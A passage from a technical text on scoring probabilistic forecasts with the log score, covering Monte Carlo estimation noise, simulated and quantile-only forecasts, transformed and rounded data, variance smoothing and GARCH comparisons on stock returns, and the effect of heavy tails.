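| Difference of marginal likelihoods | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The data and the model were the same in every run, so the spread in the first row came only from the random numbers. Much of it was due to the third quarter of 1980, when the funds rate fell in a way that had almost no probability under the model. Over 200 repetitions, the estimated score for that quarter varied widely and was usually too low. Even with 20,000 draws, it could differ by 4 to 5 nats from one repetition to the next. Averaged over 200 quarters, that moves the mean log score by 0.020 to 0.025 nat, which is as large as many of the differences analysts use to choose between models.

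The second row relies on the identity from the previous section, under which the total score is the log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the training data. Estimating these two quantities replaces 200 simulations with two. It also avoids the tail problem, as an identity due to Siddhartha Chib shows. For any parameter value $\theta^*$,

$$p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = p(y_t \mid \theta^*, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\;\frac{p(\theta^* \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p(\theta^* \mid y_1,\dots,y_t)}.$$

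Only the first factor is a density evaluated at the outlier, and the model gives that factor exactly. The analyst needs simulation only for the two posterior densities at $\theta^*$, and can choose $\theta^*$ where draws are plentiful. Chib's method needs a simulation scheme called Gibbs sampling. Bridge sampling, which compares the posterior with a simpler distribution fitted to the draws, works for a wider range of models.

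Gustafsson and Villani also compared the estimators on a version of the model with Student t errors, under which the 1980 quarter is much less surprising. They computed each total 50 times, using 2,000 draws each time.

| Estimator | Average total log score | Standard deviation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-then-log at each date | −921.34 | 0.54 | 27.0 |
| Difference of marginal likelihoods, Chib's method | −921.22 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
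| Difference of marginal likelihoods, bridge sampling | −921.20 | 0.09 | 470.5 |

These figures agree with the bias formula. Half the variance of the date-by-date total is 0.15, and its average is 0.12 to 0.14 lower than the other two.

For one ordinary observation, the alternative is noisier than the usual estimator because it subtracts two estimates with independent errors. Its advantage grows over a long holdout, as the errors of the date-by-date estimator accumulate. In this example, the version with bridge sampling was very slow, mostly because of the sampler that produced its draws. The most important drawback is that the alternative needs an accurate marginal likelihood, which is hard to compute for models with very many parameters or irregular posteriors. Gustafsson and Villani leave open which estimator is better for such models. An analyst with the heavier-tailed model still needs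 the method, because showing that this model beats the Gaussian one requires scoring the Gaussian one too.

The problem also affects leave-one-out cross-validation. Standard software flags observations where its shortcut is unreliable, and recommends refitting the model without each of them and using the average-then-log estimator. Gustafsson and Villani tested this approach on the finishing times of 35 Scottish hill races, where they could calculate the exact answer. They compared a mild prior with a vague one over 400 runs. The estimated scores for the two priors overlapped, so the choice of random seed could reverse the ranking of the priors. When Gustafsson and Villani rescored the flagged races by differencing marginal likelihoods, the two sets of scores separated clearly.

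### Simulated outcomes

Some forecasters supply only simulated values of the next observation, so the scorer has to estimate a density from them. The usual method is a kernel estimate, which centres a bell curve of width $h$ on each simulated value and averages the curves. A common rule sets $h$ to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the values, divided by the fifth root of their number.

The kernel estimate works well in the middle of the distribution and badly in the tails. Suppose the true forecast is a standard Gaussian and the scorer has 1,000 simulated values, the largest of which is 3.24. The bandwidth rule gives $h = 0.266$. If the outcome is 5, the correct score is −13.4, but the kernel estimate gives −28.4, because the center of the nearest bell curve is 6.6 of its standard deviations away.

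Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic Forecasting and Comparative Model Assessment Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, measured the loss in a simulation where the true forecast was a Student t with 14 degrees of freedom. They compared kernel estimates with mixtures of parametric densities, the average over parameter draws described above. A mixture of 50 parameter draws had a lower median Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true forecast than a kernel estimate from 20,000 simulated outcomes. The mixture also did well when they forecast US output growth over 74 quarters with 16 parallel simulations. Its mean log scores varied least between simulations and tended to be the best.

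A third option is to fit a single Gaussian to the mean and standard deviation of the simulated values. This is stable, but it scores only the forecast's mean and variance, so if the forecast isn't Gaussian, more simulation won't remove the error.

Forecasters can often avoid having to estimate the density from simulated values. A program that simulates an outcome usually draws it from a known distribution in its last step, such as a Gaussian with some mean and standard deviation. If the forecaster saves the mean and standard deviation from each run instead of the simulated value, the scorer can compute the density of the resulting mixture by averaging the Gaussian densities at the actual outcome.

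For counts, a scorer could estimate the probability of the outcome as the fraction of simulated values that equal the outcome. But an outcome with a true probability of 0.001 is missing from 1,000 simulated values 37% of the time, which makes the score minus infinity. The R package that Bosse, Gruson and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) does not compute a log score for discrete forecasts supplied as samples. They also warn that for continuous forecasts, a score estimated from few samples may be far from the exact one, and that this problem is worse for the log score than for the CRPS.

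### Quantiles only

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles for deaths or seven for cases. The 0.99 quantile, for example, is the value that the count would stay below with probability 0.99. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) explains why the log score does not suit this format. A smooth curve through the quantiles gives a reasonable density between them, but beyond the outermost quantiles the forecast gives only the total probability, which is 1% on each side for deaths, and not how that probability is spread.

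Their illustration starts from the quantiles of a lognormal distribution, for which the logarithm of the count is Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. They then replace its tails with normal or Cauchy tails that match the two outermost quantiles on each side. All three versions have the same 23 quantiles, the highest of which is 175. The same recipe gives these scores for counts beyond that point:

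| Assumed upper tail | Log score if the count is 300 | Log score if the count is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | −11.74 | −16.25 |
| Normal | −12.89 | −25.79 |
| Cauchy | −11.04 | −12.57 |

If one of 100 forecasts had an observed count of 500, the mean log score would differ by 0.13 nat depending on whether the scorer assumed a normal or a Cauchy tail. Such outliers did occur, for example when authorities reported a backlog of cases or deaths in one week.

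The format fixes the probability between each pair of quantiles, so scoring the probability of the interval that contains the outcome doesn't help. A team with narrow intervals and a team with wide ones would get the same score whenever the outcome fell between the same two quantile levels. A scorer who still wants a log score should choose one rule for the tails before seeing any outcomes, apply it to every forecaster, and report how the ranking changes under another rule. The Hub instead used the weighted interval score, which needs only the quantiles.

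### Transformed data

Forecasters often model a transformation of the data, such as the logarithm of a price. Adding $\ln|g'(y)|$ to a score for $z = g(y)$ converts it to a score for $y$ (see the first section). Suppose one model gives the log of tomorrow's price a Gaussian distribution with mean ln 100 and standard deviation 0.02, and another gives the price itself a Gaussian distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 2. These forecasts are almost the same. If the price turns out to be 103, the first model scores +1.901 on the log scale and the second scores −2.737 on the price scale. Adding the derivative term, −ln 103 = −4.635, brings the first score to −2.734. Without this correction, the model of log prices would appear better by more than 4.6 nats a day.

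| What the model describes | Term to add for a score on the scale of $y_t$ |
|---|---|
| $\ln y_t$ | $-\ln y_t$ |
| $\sqrt{y_t}$ | $-\ln(2\sqrt{y_t})$ |
| $(y_t - a)/b$ | $-\ln b$ |
| $y_t - y_{t-1}$ | 0 |
| $100\ln(y_t/y_{t-1})$ | $\ln 100 - \ln y_t$ |

Differencing needs no correction because the previous value is known, so subtracting it only shifts the distribution. Rescaling needs a correction, and $b$ differs by date when software rescales each stretch of data by its own standard deviation.

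### Rounded data

A forecaster can exploit rounded data to raise the score without knowing anything more about the weather. In the three days of temperature forecasts, every outcome was a multiple of half a degree. A forecaster who noticed this could take the narrow forecast and squeeze the probability of each half-degree interval into a spike at its centre. Spikes with a standard deviation of 0.001 degrees would multiply the density at each outcome by about 200, adding 5.3 nats a day, and narrower spikes would add more.

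The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose that 2% of daily returns are exactly zero because the price did not change, and that the model's ordinary density at zero is 0.5. A model that moves 2% of its probability into a spike at zero with a standard deviation of one millionth gains 0.17 nat per day on average. If the spike is a million times narrower, the gain is 0.45. Giving zero extra probability is a real improvement, but the size of the gain depends on the arbitrary width of the spike.

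The remedy is to score the probability of the interval that rounds to the recorded value. If the data have a rounding unit $\delta$ and the forecast has distribution function $P_t$, the score is

$$\ln\left[P_t\!\left(y_t + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) - P_t\!\left(y_t - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\right].$$

Narrowing a spike within the interval doesn't improve this score. Liu, Wu and Meeker (2015), in *Understanding and Addressing the Unbounded "Likelihood" Problem*, recommend the same change when fitting models, because a likelihood computed from densities can grow without bound. They say an analyst can usually infer from the data how they were rounded, and otherwise has to choose an interval width.

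When the forecast is smooth over the interval, the new score is close to the old one plus $\ln\delta$, which is the same for every forecaster. On the third day of the example, the narrow forecast gives the interval from 15.25 to 15.75 a probability of 0.00924, so its score is −4.684, while the density gives −4.044 + ln 0.5 = −4.737. The correction therefore matters mainly when some forecasts are narrow relative to the rounding unit, or when a flexible model may have put spikes on repeated values. It also makes continuous forecasts of counts comparable with discrete ones, with $\delta = 1$.

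The subtraction fails in the upper tail of a Gaussian when both ends of the interval are more than about 8.3 standard deviations above the centre, because double-precision arithmetic rounds the distribution function to 1 at each end and the difference is zero. Subtracting the probabilities of exceeding each end avoids this problem.

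## Following a variance that changes

The variance of many series changes over time. Share prices are more volatile in some periods than in others, and wind power varies more in stormy weeks. A forecaster who uses one variance throughout therefore states the wrong variance on nearly every date. The usual remedy is to estimate the current variance from recent errors, and the main choice is how quickly to discount older ones.

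### Smoothing and its relatives

Variance smoothing keeps a running estimate $v_t$ and updates it with each new squared error:

$$v_{t+1} = \lambda v_t + (1-\lambda)\,e_t^2.$$

The weight on the past, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1. Repeated substitution shows that the squared error $j$ steps before the latest has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^j$, so the weights halve every $-\ln 2/\ln\lambda$ observations. J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics method for daily returns uses $\lambda = 0.94$, which gives a half-life of about 11 days, according to *A Simple Method for Predicting Covariance Matrices of Financial Returns* (2023). *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) reports that half-lives in use range from a few days to several hundred, depending on the purpose. Some authors instead use $\lambda$ for the weight on the newest squared error, so a published 0.06 may mean the same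 as 0.94 here.

An average of $n$ equally weighted values has squared weights that sum to $1/n$. The squared weights of the smoother sum to

$$(1-\lambda)^2\left(1+\lambda^2+\lambda^4+\dots\right) = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1-\lambda^2} = \frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

so the smoothed variance is as precise as an average of $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ squared errors, if the true variance is constant. This effective number is 32 for $\lambda = 0.94$ and 66 for $\lambda = 0.97$.

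Three related methods appear throughout the literature:

- GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity) adds a constant to the recursion, $v_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha e_t^2 + \beta v_t$, which pulls the variance towards a long-run level when $\alpha + \beta < 1$.
- Stochastic volatility treats the log variance as a hidden quantity with random shocks of its own, whereas in GARCH the past observations determine the variance exactly. *Forecasting Oil Volatility through Network Models with GARCH-Informed Correlation Weights* (2025) gives the standard version, in which the log variance follows a first-order autoregression.
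- A variance discount factor, used in dynamic linear models (regressions whose coefficients drift), reduces the weight of past evidence about the variance by a fixed proportion at each step.

*Bayesian Forecasting of Stock Returns on the JSE* (Kyakutwika and Bartlett, 2023) gives the updating rules for a variance with discount factor $\lambda$. The forecaster holds a variance estimate and a number of degrees of freedom, which measures how much evidence supports the estimate. Each step multiplies the degrees of freedom by $\lambda$ and then adds one for the new error, so their value after each update settles at $1/(1-\lambda)$. Once it has settled, and if the mean is known, the variance estimate follows exactly the smoothing recursion above, but the forecast is a Student t with $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ degrees of freedom instead of a Gaussian.

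### Too much smoothing and too little

Suppose the true variance is 1 half the time and 4 half the time, and a forecaster always states the average, 2.5. The expected error penalty averages $2.5/(2\times2.5) = \tfrac12$, the same as for a forecaster who knows the variance each day. Only the variance penalty differs. The log of the stated variance is $\ln 2.5$, while the log of the true variance averages $\ln 2$, so the forecaster loses

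$$\tfrac12\ln 2.5 - \tfrac12\ln 2 = 0.112 \text{ nat}$$

per observation. For any pattern of variances, the best constant loses half the log of the ratio between their arithmetic and geometric means. A smoother can recover most of this loss if each level lasts for months. If the variance switched at random every day, past errors would give no warning and no choice of $\lambda$ would help.

Too little smoothing leaves the estimate at the mercy of a few errors. Suppose the true variance is constant at $\sigma^2$ and the forecaster averages the squares of $n$ independent Gaussian errors. The estimate divided by $\sigma^2$ is a chi-squared variable with $n$ degrees of freedom, divided by $n$. Averaging the cost of a wrong variance ratio over its distribution gives

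$$\tfrac12\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac n2\right) - \ln\tfrac n2 + \frac{2}{n-2}\right],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log of the gamma function. The cost is 0.073 nat for 10 errors and 0.0175 for 32. It is infinite for two errors or fewer, because the estimate then falls close to zero too often. An exponential smoother with the same effective number loses about as much.

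The same approximation applies to both losses. If the stated variance is $1+\delta$ times the true one and $\delta$ is small, the expected log-likelihood per step falls by about $\delta^2/4$. The sampling error of the smoothed variance adds $2(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ to the average of $\delta^2$, because the square of a Gaussian error with variance $\sigma^2$ has a variance of $2\sigma^4$.

For the lag, suppose that the log variance moves each day by an independent step with variance $q$. The smoother has put weight $1-\lambda^i$ on errors that reflect the step taken $i$ days ago, so it misses a share $\lambda^i$ of that step. Adding up the squared shares gives $q/(1-\lambda^2)$, and the total cost is about

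$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2(1+\lambda)} + \frac{q}{4(1-\lambda^2)}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest when $q = 2(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda$. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2026) gives the same relation for the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a level that moves in random steps, with the ratio of step variance to noise variance in place of $q/2$.

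By this formula, $\lambda = 0.94$ is best when the variance typically changes by about 9% a day. The table shows the approximate losses in average log-likelihood in that case.

| $\lambda$ | Half-life | Effective number | Cost of sampling error | Cost of lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 19 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| 0.94 | 11.2 | 32 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 0.97 | 22.8 | 66 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
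| 0.98 | 34.3 | 99 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.053 |

At the best $\lambda$ the two costs are nearly equal and total $(1-\lambda)/(2\lambda)$. This is about the cost of estimating a constant variance from $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ errors, which is 15.7 errors when $\lambda = 0.94$. The Student t forecast from the variance discount model has exactly $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ degrees of freedom. This is about half the effective number of errors, because the variance may have changed since the errors occurred.

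The total is also flat near its minimum. Moving from 0.94 to 0.90 raises it by less than 0.005 nat per observation, and moving to 0.97 raises it by 0.008. If variances really changed in small, steady steps, the exact choice would hardly matter.

### After a jump

Real variances sometimes jump. Suppose a smoother has settled at 1 and the true variance rises to 9 overnight. The first forecast after the jump still states 1, a ninth of the right value, and its expected loss is

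$$\tfrac12\left(\ln\tfrac19 + 9 - 1\right) = 2.90 \text{ nats}.$$

The smoother can raise its stated variance only after a large error. If every squared error after the jump equals its expected value of 9, the stated variance after $k$ such errors is $9 - 8\lambda^k$.

| Day after the jump | Stated variance, $\lambda = 0.94$ | Loss | Stated variance, $\lambda = 0.97$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
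| 1 | 1.00 | 2.90 | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.64 | 1.24 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 0.54 | 1.92 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 4.42 | 0.16 | 2.92 | 0.48 |
| Sum of days 1 to 10 | | 8.2 | | 12.4 |

Over ten days the slower smoother, $\lambda = 0.97$, loses 4.2 nats more. When the variance is constant, its smaller sampling error gains it only 0.008 or 0.009 nat a day, so it needs roughly 500 days without a jump, about two years of trading, to make up for one jump. In a holdout of 1,000 days with no jumps it would lead by 8 or 9 nats, and two jumps of this size would roughly cancel that lead. Which $\lambda$ scores higher can therefore depend on whether the holdout contains a third jump.

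A fall in variance lowers the score less at first but takes longer to correct. When the variance drops from 9 back to 1, the first forecast loses only 0.65 nat. The stated variance then takes weeks to come down, and with $\lambda = 0.94$ the losses add up to about 12 nats over the next two months, compared with 9 after the rise. A plot of daily scores shows the rise as a spike and the fall as a shallow dip that is easy to overlook.

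### Floors and integrated forecasts

A variance floor is a minimum for the stated variance. It protects against the smoother's worst failure, a stated variance close to zero. Suppose a sensor sticks and the error is exactly zero for 50 observations. With $\lambda = 0.94$, a smoothed variance of 1 shrinks to 0.045. When the sensor recovers, an ordinary squared error of 1 scores 9.0 nats lower than it would with the right variance. A floor of 0.25 would limit the loss to 0.8 nats, and would not lower the score as long as the true variance stays well above the floor.

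When the calm variance is 1, setting a floor of 2 on the stated variance adds a total of 2.6 nats to the log-likelihood over the first three days after the variance jumps to 9. But it subtracts 0.097 nat on every calm day, so it improves the average score only if such jumps come at least about once every 27 days.

GARCH has a floor built in, because its variance cannot stay below $\omega/(1-\beta)$. Donker van Heel and Shephard arrive at a stationary GARCH model by anchoring the smoother to the long-run variance. One of their settings, with $\lambda = 0.93$ and 5% of the weight on the anchor, gives

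$$v_{t+1} = 0.004\,V + 0.066\,e_t^2 + 0.930\,v_t,$$

where $V$ is the long-run variance. This keeps $v_t$ above about 5% of $V$. With 30% of the weight on the anchor, the floor rises to 32%. They estimate both the anchor's weight and $\lambda$ by maximising the one-step log-likelihood.

An integrated forecast reduces the loss after a jump in variance without raising the forecast variance every day. For $\lambda = 0.94$, the variance discount model's forecast is a Student t with 15.7 degrees of freedom. On the first day after the variance jumps from 1 to 9, its expected loss is 1.47 nats, about half the Gaussian's 2.90. On a calm day when the variance estimate is exactly right, the heavier tails add only 0.005 nat to the expected loss. When the estimate is uncertain, they usually help, as the previous section's comparison of plug-in and integrated forecasts showed.

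### Choosing the weight before the holdout

The analyst can choose $\lambda$ with the same score used to evaluate the forecasts. For each of a range of values, the analyst runs the smoother through the training data and computes the mean one-step log score after a starting period, then uses the best value on the holdout. The training data, like the holdout, should include at least one turbulent period. The scores should use the same density as the final forecasts, because a $\lambda$ that is best for Gaussian forecasts partly reflects how heavily the Gaussian score penalizes the days after a jump, and may not be best for a Student t.

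Lau and McSharry (2010) followed this order for one benchmark in *Approaches for Multi-Step Density Forecasts with Application to Aggregated Wind Power*. Their data were the output of 64 Irish wind farms at 15-minute intervals for about six months. The benchmark averaged 14 past distributions with exponentially declining weights. They chose the rate of decline by maximising the one-step log-likelihood on the first 11,008 observations, then forecast the remaining 5,504. They used the same rate for every horizon up to 24 hours because separate rates brought no significant improvement.

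The same study compared variance smoothing with GARCH. A GARCH-type model of transformed data gave the best forecasts, by a small margin under several proper scores. A method that smoothed the mean and variance together was faster to compute and more robust to the length of the training data.

A different criterion can lead to a different $\lambda$. *Asset volatility forecasting* (2021) used squared errors of the whole covariance matrix for 22 large US companies from 2000 to 2020, and the best values were 0.92 for forecasts one week ahead, 0.95 for two weeks and 0.98 for a month. Squared error treats an error of 1 in the variance the same whether the true variance is 2 or 20, so turbulent periods dominate the choice. The log score instead depends on the ratio of stated to true variance. These values are therefore reasonable starting points for a search, but the search is still needed. For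 discount factors, the R package *exdqlm* (2026) offers selection by the CRPS or by a posterior predictive loss, and either may also give a different value.

The weight can also change over time. Lillo, Livieri and Palmari (2026), in *Online Learning of Scale Parameters in Score-Driven Filters*, adjust the weight on new data after every observation, in the direction that would have improved the latest one-step log score. They first tested this with a smoothed mean instead of a variance, on 256 simulated series in which the ideal weight shifted over time. The average log score was −2.164 for the best constant weight, −2.100 for their best adaptive rule, and −2.025 for a forecaster who knew the ideal weights. The adaptive rule closed nearly half of the gap between the best constant weight and the ideal weights, although they had tuned its settings on the same simulated data.

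The results on market data were weaker. In forecasts of log realised variance (a measure of daily variance computed from prices within the day), the adaptive weight had a better average log score than a constant one for 11 of 12 equity indices, though Lillo and colleagues describe the evidence for individual markets as mixed. When they scored daily returns instead, their statistical test could not exclude the constant weight from the set of best models in any market. An adaptive weight has extra settings to estimate, and daily returns contain little information about whether one weight is slightly better than another.

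Another approach runs several filters in parallel. Abélès, de Vilmarest and Wintemberger (2024), in *Adaptive Time Series Forecasting with Markovian Variance Switching*, gave each filter a different variance for the drift of its coefficients and shifted weight towards the filters that had recently forecast well. They wanted the method to react quickly when French electricity use changed in the 2020 lockdowns and settle down afterwards. They first measured recent performance by squared error. When they then tried the log-likelihood, they also had to estimate the noise variance, because the log-likelihood depends strongly on it.

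### Thirty years of daily stock returns

Geweke and Amisano's comparison of S&P 500 forecasts shows how much modeling a changing variance improves scores on real data. The 7,324 one-day forecasts run from December 1976 to December 2005, and each model was fitted to a rolling window of 1,250 trading days. The scores below are for returns in percent.

| Model | How the variance or distribution changes | Estimation | Total log score | Nats per day |
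|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Constant within each window | Maximum likelihood | −10,570.80 | −1.443 |
| GARCH | Recursion on squared errors | Maximum likelihood | −9,574.41 | −1.307 |
| EGARCH | Recursion on the log variance | Maximum likelihood | −9,549.41 | −1.304 |
| Stochastic volatility | Hidden log variance | Bayesian | −9,460.93 | −1.292 |
| Markov normal mixture | Hidden states, each with its own distribution | Bayesian | −9,336.60 | −1.275 |
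| t-GARCH | As GARCH, with Student t errors | Bayesian | −9,317.50 | −1.272 |

Geweke and Amisano also give the t-GARCH score as −9,315.50 in their text. The gaps they report, from 19 to 1,253 nats behind t-GARCH, match the table.

Moving from the constant-variance Gaussian to GARCH adds 0.136 nat a day, or about 15% more density on the typical return. The Gaussian model's rolling window already let its variance follow slow changes over several years, so the gain comes from following changes over days and months. It is slightly larger than the 0.112 nat that a constant variance loses when the true variance alternates between 1 and 4.

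Further refinements of the variance recursion add much less. EGARCH, in which a fall in prices usually raises the variance more than an equal rise does, gains only 0.003 nat a day over GARCH, while t-GARCH gains 0.035.

This last comparison changes two things, because the first three models used plug-in forecasts and the other three used integrated ones. The effect of integration is probably small. In a stable model, each estimated parameter lowers a plug-in forecast's score by about $1/(2n)$ nat per observation. With $n = 1{,}250$ and four GARCH parameters, that is about 12 nats over the holdout. GARCH and t-GARCH differ by 257 nats, so most of the gap must come from the shape of the errors.

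In *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of assets returns* (2008), Amisano and Geweke applied both predictive likelihoods and the PIT to five models of the same returns, and each method revealed strengths and weaknesses that the other did not.

Newer studies also suggest that the basic recursion is hard to improve on. *Long-memory GARCH via a two-dimensional Markov chain* (2026) found that a GARCH model with long memory, in which old shocks fade more slowly, scored about the same as ordinary GARCH. It tested the models on the last 30% of each sample, updating the variances daily and refitting the parameters every 250 trading days. The score was QLIKE, which has the same form as the log-likelihood lost by forecasting the wrong variance, but uses a measured variance in place of the true one.

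Estimating the recursion may still be better than fixing it in advance. In *Parsimonious and Flexible Parameterizations for Realized Covariance Matrix Models* (2026), new models with estimated dynamics beat a smoother with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.96 on Dow Jones stocks when scored with a similar loss.

*Split-Session Cluster GARCH for Overnight and Intraday Returns* (2026) ranks its models by out-of-sample log-likelihood. The models are fitted to data from 2005 to 2021 and forecast overnight and daytime returns on six assets over 753 days from 2022 to 2024. Two ways of updating the variances and correlations both performed poorly with Gaussian errors. The best model, with a total log-likelihood of −9,925, combined one of these update rules with heavy tails that differed between sectors and between night and day. In this comparison too, a large part of the available gain came from the choice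 of error distribution.

### When the score and the absolute error disagree

Discount factors also control how fast regression coefficients drift, and the drift with the best log score can be slower than the drift that is best by other criteria. In *Bayesian Forecasting & Scalable Multivariate Volatility Analysis Using Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Models*, Gruber and West (2016) forecast the daily returns of the S&P 500 index and 400 of its member stocks. Their model explains each return partly by the same day's returns on about 20 other series, and the coefficients on those series determine how the stocks move together. At each step the model divides the uncertainty about these coefficients by a discount factor, so a factor closer to 1 makes them change more slowly. They tried five values of this factor and kept the variance discount factor at 0.95 throughout.

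| Discount factor for the links between stocks | Predictive log-likelihood, 2003–2013 | Mean absolute error of point forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | −661.6 | 1.399% |
| 0.996 | −655.8 | 1.401% |
| 0.997 | −650.4 | 1.408% |
| 0.998 | −646.1 | 1.397% |
| 0.999 | −642.6 | 1.398% |

The log-likelihood rises at every step towards 0.999, while the absolute error hardly changes. Gruber and West write that the absolute error favours 0.997, but in their table that value has the largest error of the five and 0.998 has the smallest. The five errors differ by less than 1%, so they give little reason to choose one value over another. This is unsurprising because these coefficients mainly affect the variances and covariances of the forecast, which the absolute error does not measure.

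Gruber and West nevertheless recommend values between 0.995 and 0.997, because with higher values the links between stocks adapted too slowly in times of dramatic change, and the set of related stocks hardly changed in the last few years of the data. This is a judgement about how the model should behave in a crisis. The slower links had a higher log-likelihood over the whole period, which includes the 2008 crisis. A portfolio manager may still care more about crisis days than about the average day. Scoring the turbulent months separately would test whether the faster links help then, which plots of the coefficients cannot do.

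## Rare large errors and the shape of the tails

A forecaster can follow the variance well and still meet outcomes far from the centre of the forecast. How much such an outcome lowers the log score depends on how quickly the stated density falls away in the tails. The table compares a standard Gaussian with a Student t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have variance 1, whose log density is

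$$\ln p(y) = -0.713 - 3\ln\left(1 + \frac{y^2}{3}\right).$$

| Distance from the centre, in standard deviations | Gaussian | Student t | Lead of the Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.919 | −0.713 | +0.206 |
| 1 | −1.419 | −1.576 | −0.157 |
| 2 | −2.919 | −3.255 | −0.336 |
| 3 | −5.419 | −4.872 | +0.547 |
| 5 | −13.419 | −7.414 | +6.005 |
| 10 | −50.919 | −11.322 | +39.597 |

The two forecasts have the same mean and variance. The t has a higher density within about 0.7 standard deviations of the centre and beyond about 2.55, and a lower density in between. Doubling the distance from the centre quadruples the Gaussian's penalty. For the t, doubling a large distance adds only about 4.2 nats to the penalty.

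Suppose a holdout of 500 days contains one outcome five standard deviations out. That day shifts the difference in mean scores by 0.012 nat in the t's favour, and an outcome at ten standard deviations would shift it by 0.079. If the other 499 outcomes are Gaussian, the t scores 0.025 nat lower on each of them on average, or 12.5 nats lower in total. The outcome at five standard deviations offsets 6.0 of those nats, and one at 6.4 would offset all of them and reverse the ranking.

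The log score has no lower limit. If a forecast gives the outcome a density of zero, its score is minus infinity, and so is the mean, however many other forecasts the holdout contains. A uniform forecast between 10 and 20 degrees scores minus infinity if the temperature is 20.1, and so does a histogram forecast if the outcome falls in an empty bin. Two forecasters who each make this mistake once have the same mean score, even if one did far better on every other forecast.

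### Eighty models of stock returns

Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, measured how much the error distribution and the variance model each contribute on real data. They combined ten error distributions with eight GARCH-type variance models. They made 1,700 one-day forecasts of S&P 500 returns, from September 1996 to June 2003, estimating each model on a rolling window of 1,703 days. The table gives part of their results with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. In the APARCH variance model, as in EGARCH, price falls and rises can affect the variance differently.

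| Error distribution | GARCH | EGARCH | APARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −1.6437 | −1.6134 | −1.6135 |
| Student t | −1.6288 | −1.6070 | −1.6067 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | −1.6303 | −1.6042 | −1.6030 |
| Laplace | −1.6564 | −1.6406 | −1.6405 |

The mixture with APARCH scored highest of the 80 combinations, 0.041 nat a day above Gaussian GARCH. Replacing the Gaussian errors in Gaussian GARCH with Student t errors adds 0.015 nat, and keeping Gaussian errors but using a better variance model adds 0.030. On NASDAQ returns, the same two changes add 0.008 and 0.012.

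The gains from Student t errors and from APARCH overlap. Student t errors add 0.015 nat to GARCH but only 0.007 to APARCH, probably because some of the outliers under GARCH were days when the model's variance was too small. The Laplace distribution also has heavy tails, but it scores worse than the Gaussian in every column because it gives too little density to ordinary moves of about one standard deviation.

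Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, summarise this study as finding that the error distribution matters more than the variance model. The S&P 500 log scores don't support that, but the study's PIT-based estimates of each model's divergence from the truth do. Student t errors reduce the divergence of Gaussian GARCH from 0.028 to 0.010, while the APARCH variance model reduces it only to 0.019. The PIT estimates let the mean of each PIT depend on earlier PITs, but not its spread. They therefore partly miss errors in the variance at particular times, and the log scores are the better guide here.

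In Geweke and Amisano's longer comparison, switching to Student t errors raised the score more than refining the variance model. Their holdout includes 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. If a GARCH model had forecast a standard deviation of 2% for that day, the first table implies that the t would have outscored the Gaussian by about 40 nats, or about 15% of its total lead over Gaussian GARCH.

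### Why the average says little about the far tail

When outcomes follow the t with five degrees of freedom, the Gaussian scores on average 0.047 nat per observation worse than the t. Outcomes beyond three standard deviations are one observation in 85 but account for 81% of that gap, and those beyond five are one in 750 but account for 40%. Yet about half of all 500-day holdouts contain no outcome beyond five standard deviations. An extreme therefore tends either to dominate the mean score or to be absent from it. When it is absent, the mean contains no direct evidence about that part of the distribution.

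The problem is greater when both forecasts have heavy tails. Suppose a rival forecast is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, also with variance 1. Under the rival forecast, a ten-standard-deviation move occurs on average once in 6,900 days, compared with once in 20,000 under the true distribution. This error lowers the rival's average log-likelihood by only 0.003 nat per observation.

A short argument shows that the cost of a wrong tail can be as small as one likes. Let $q$ be the true density and let a forecaster state $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon h$, where $h$ is any other density. The stated density is never below $(1-\varepsilon)q$, so

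$$\ln\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,q(y) + \varepsilon\, h(y)\right] \;\ge\; \ln q(y) + \ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

for every outcome, and the loss on any day is at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. For example, let $q$ be the standard Gaussian and mix in 0.1% of a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The forecaster now expects a ten-standard-deviation move about once in 16,000 days, when the true rate is effectively zero, and loses at most 0.001 nat a day.

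*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves a similar result for all proper scoring rules. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a small difference in expected score need not mean similar tails. The opposite mistake can be far worse, because the plain Gaussian's expected loss is infinite if the Cauchy mixture is the truth. Even then, a holdout of 1,000 days has a 94% chance of containing no move beyond ten standard deviations, so the analyst would usually see little sign of the mistake.

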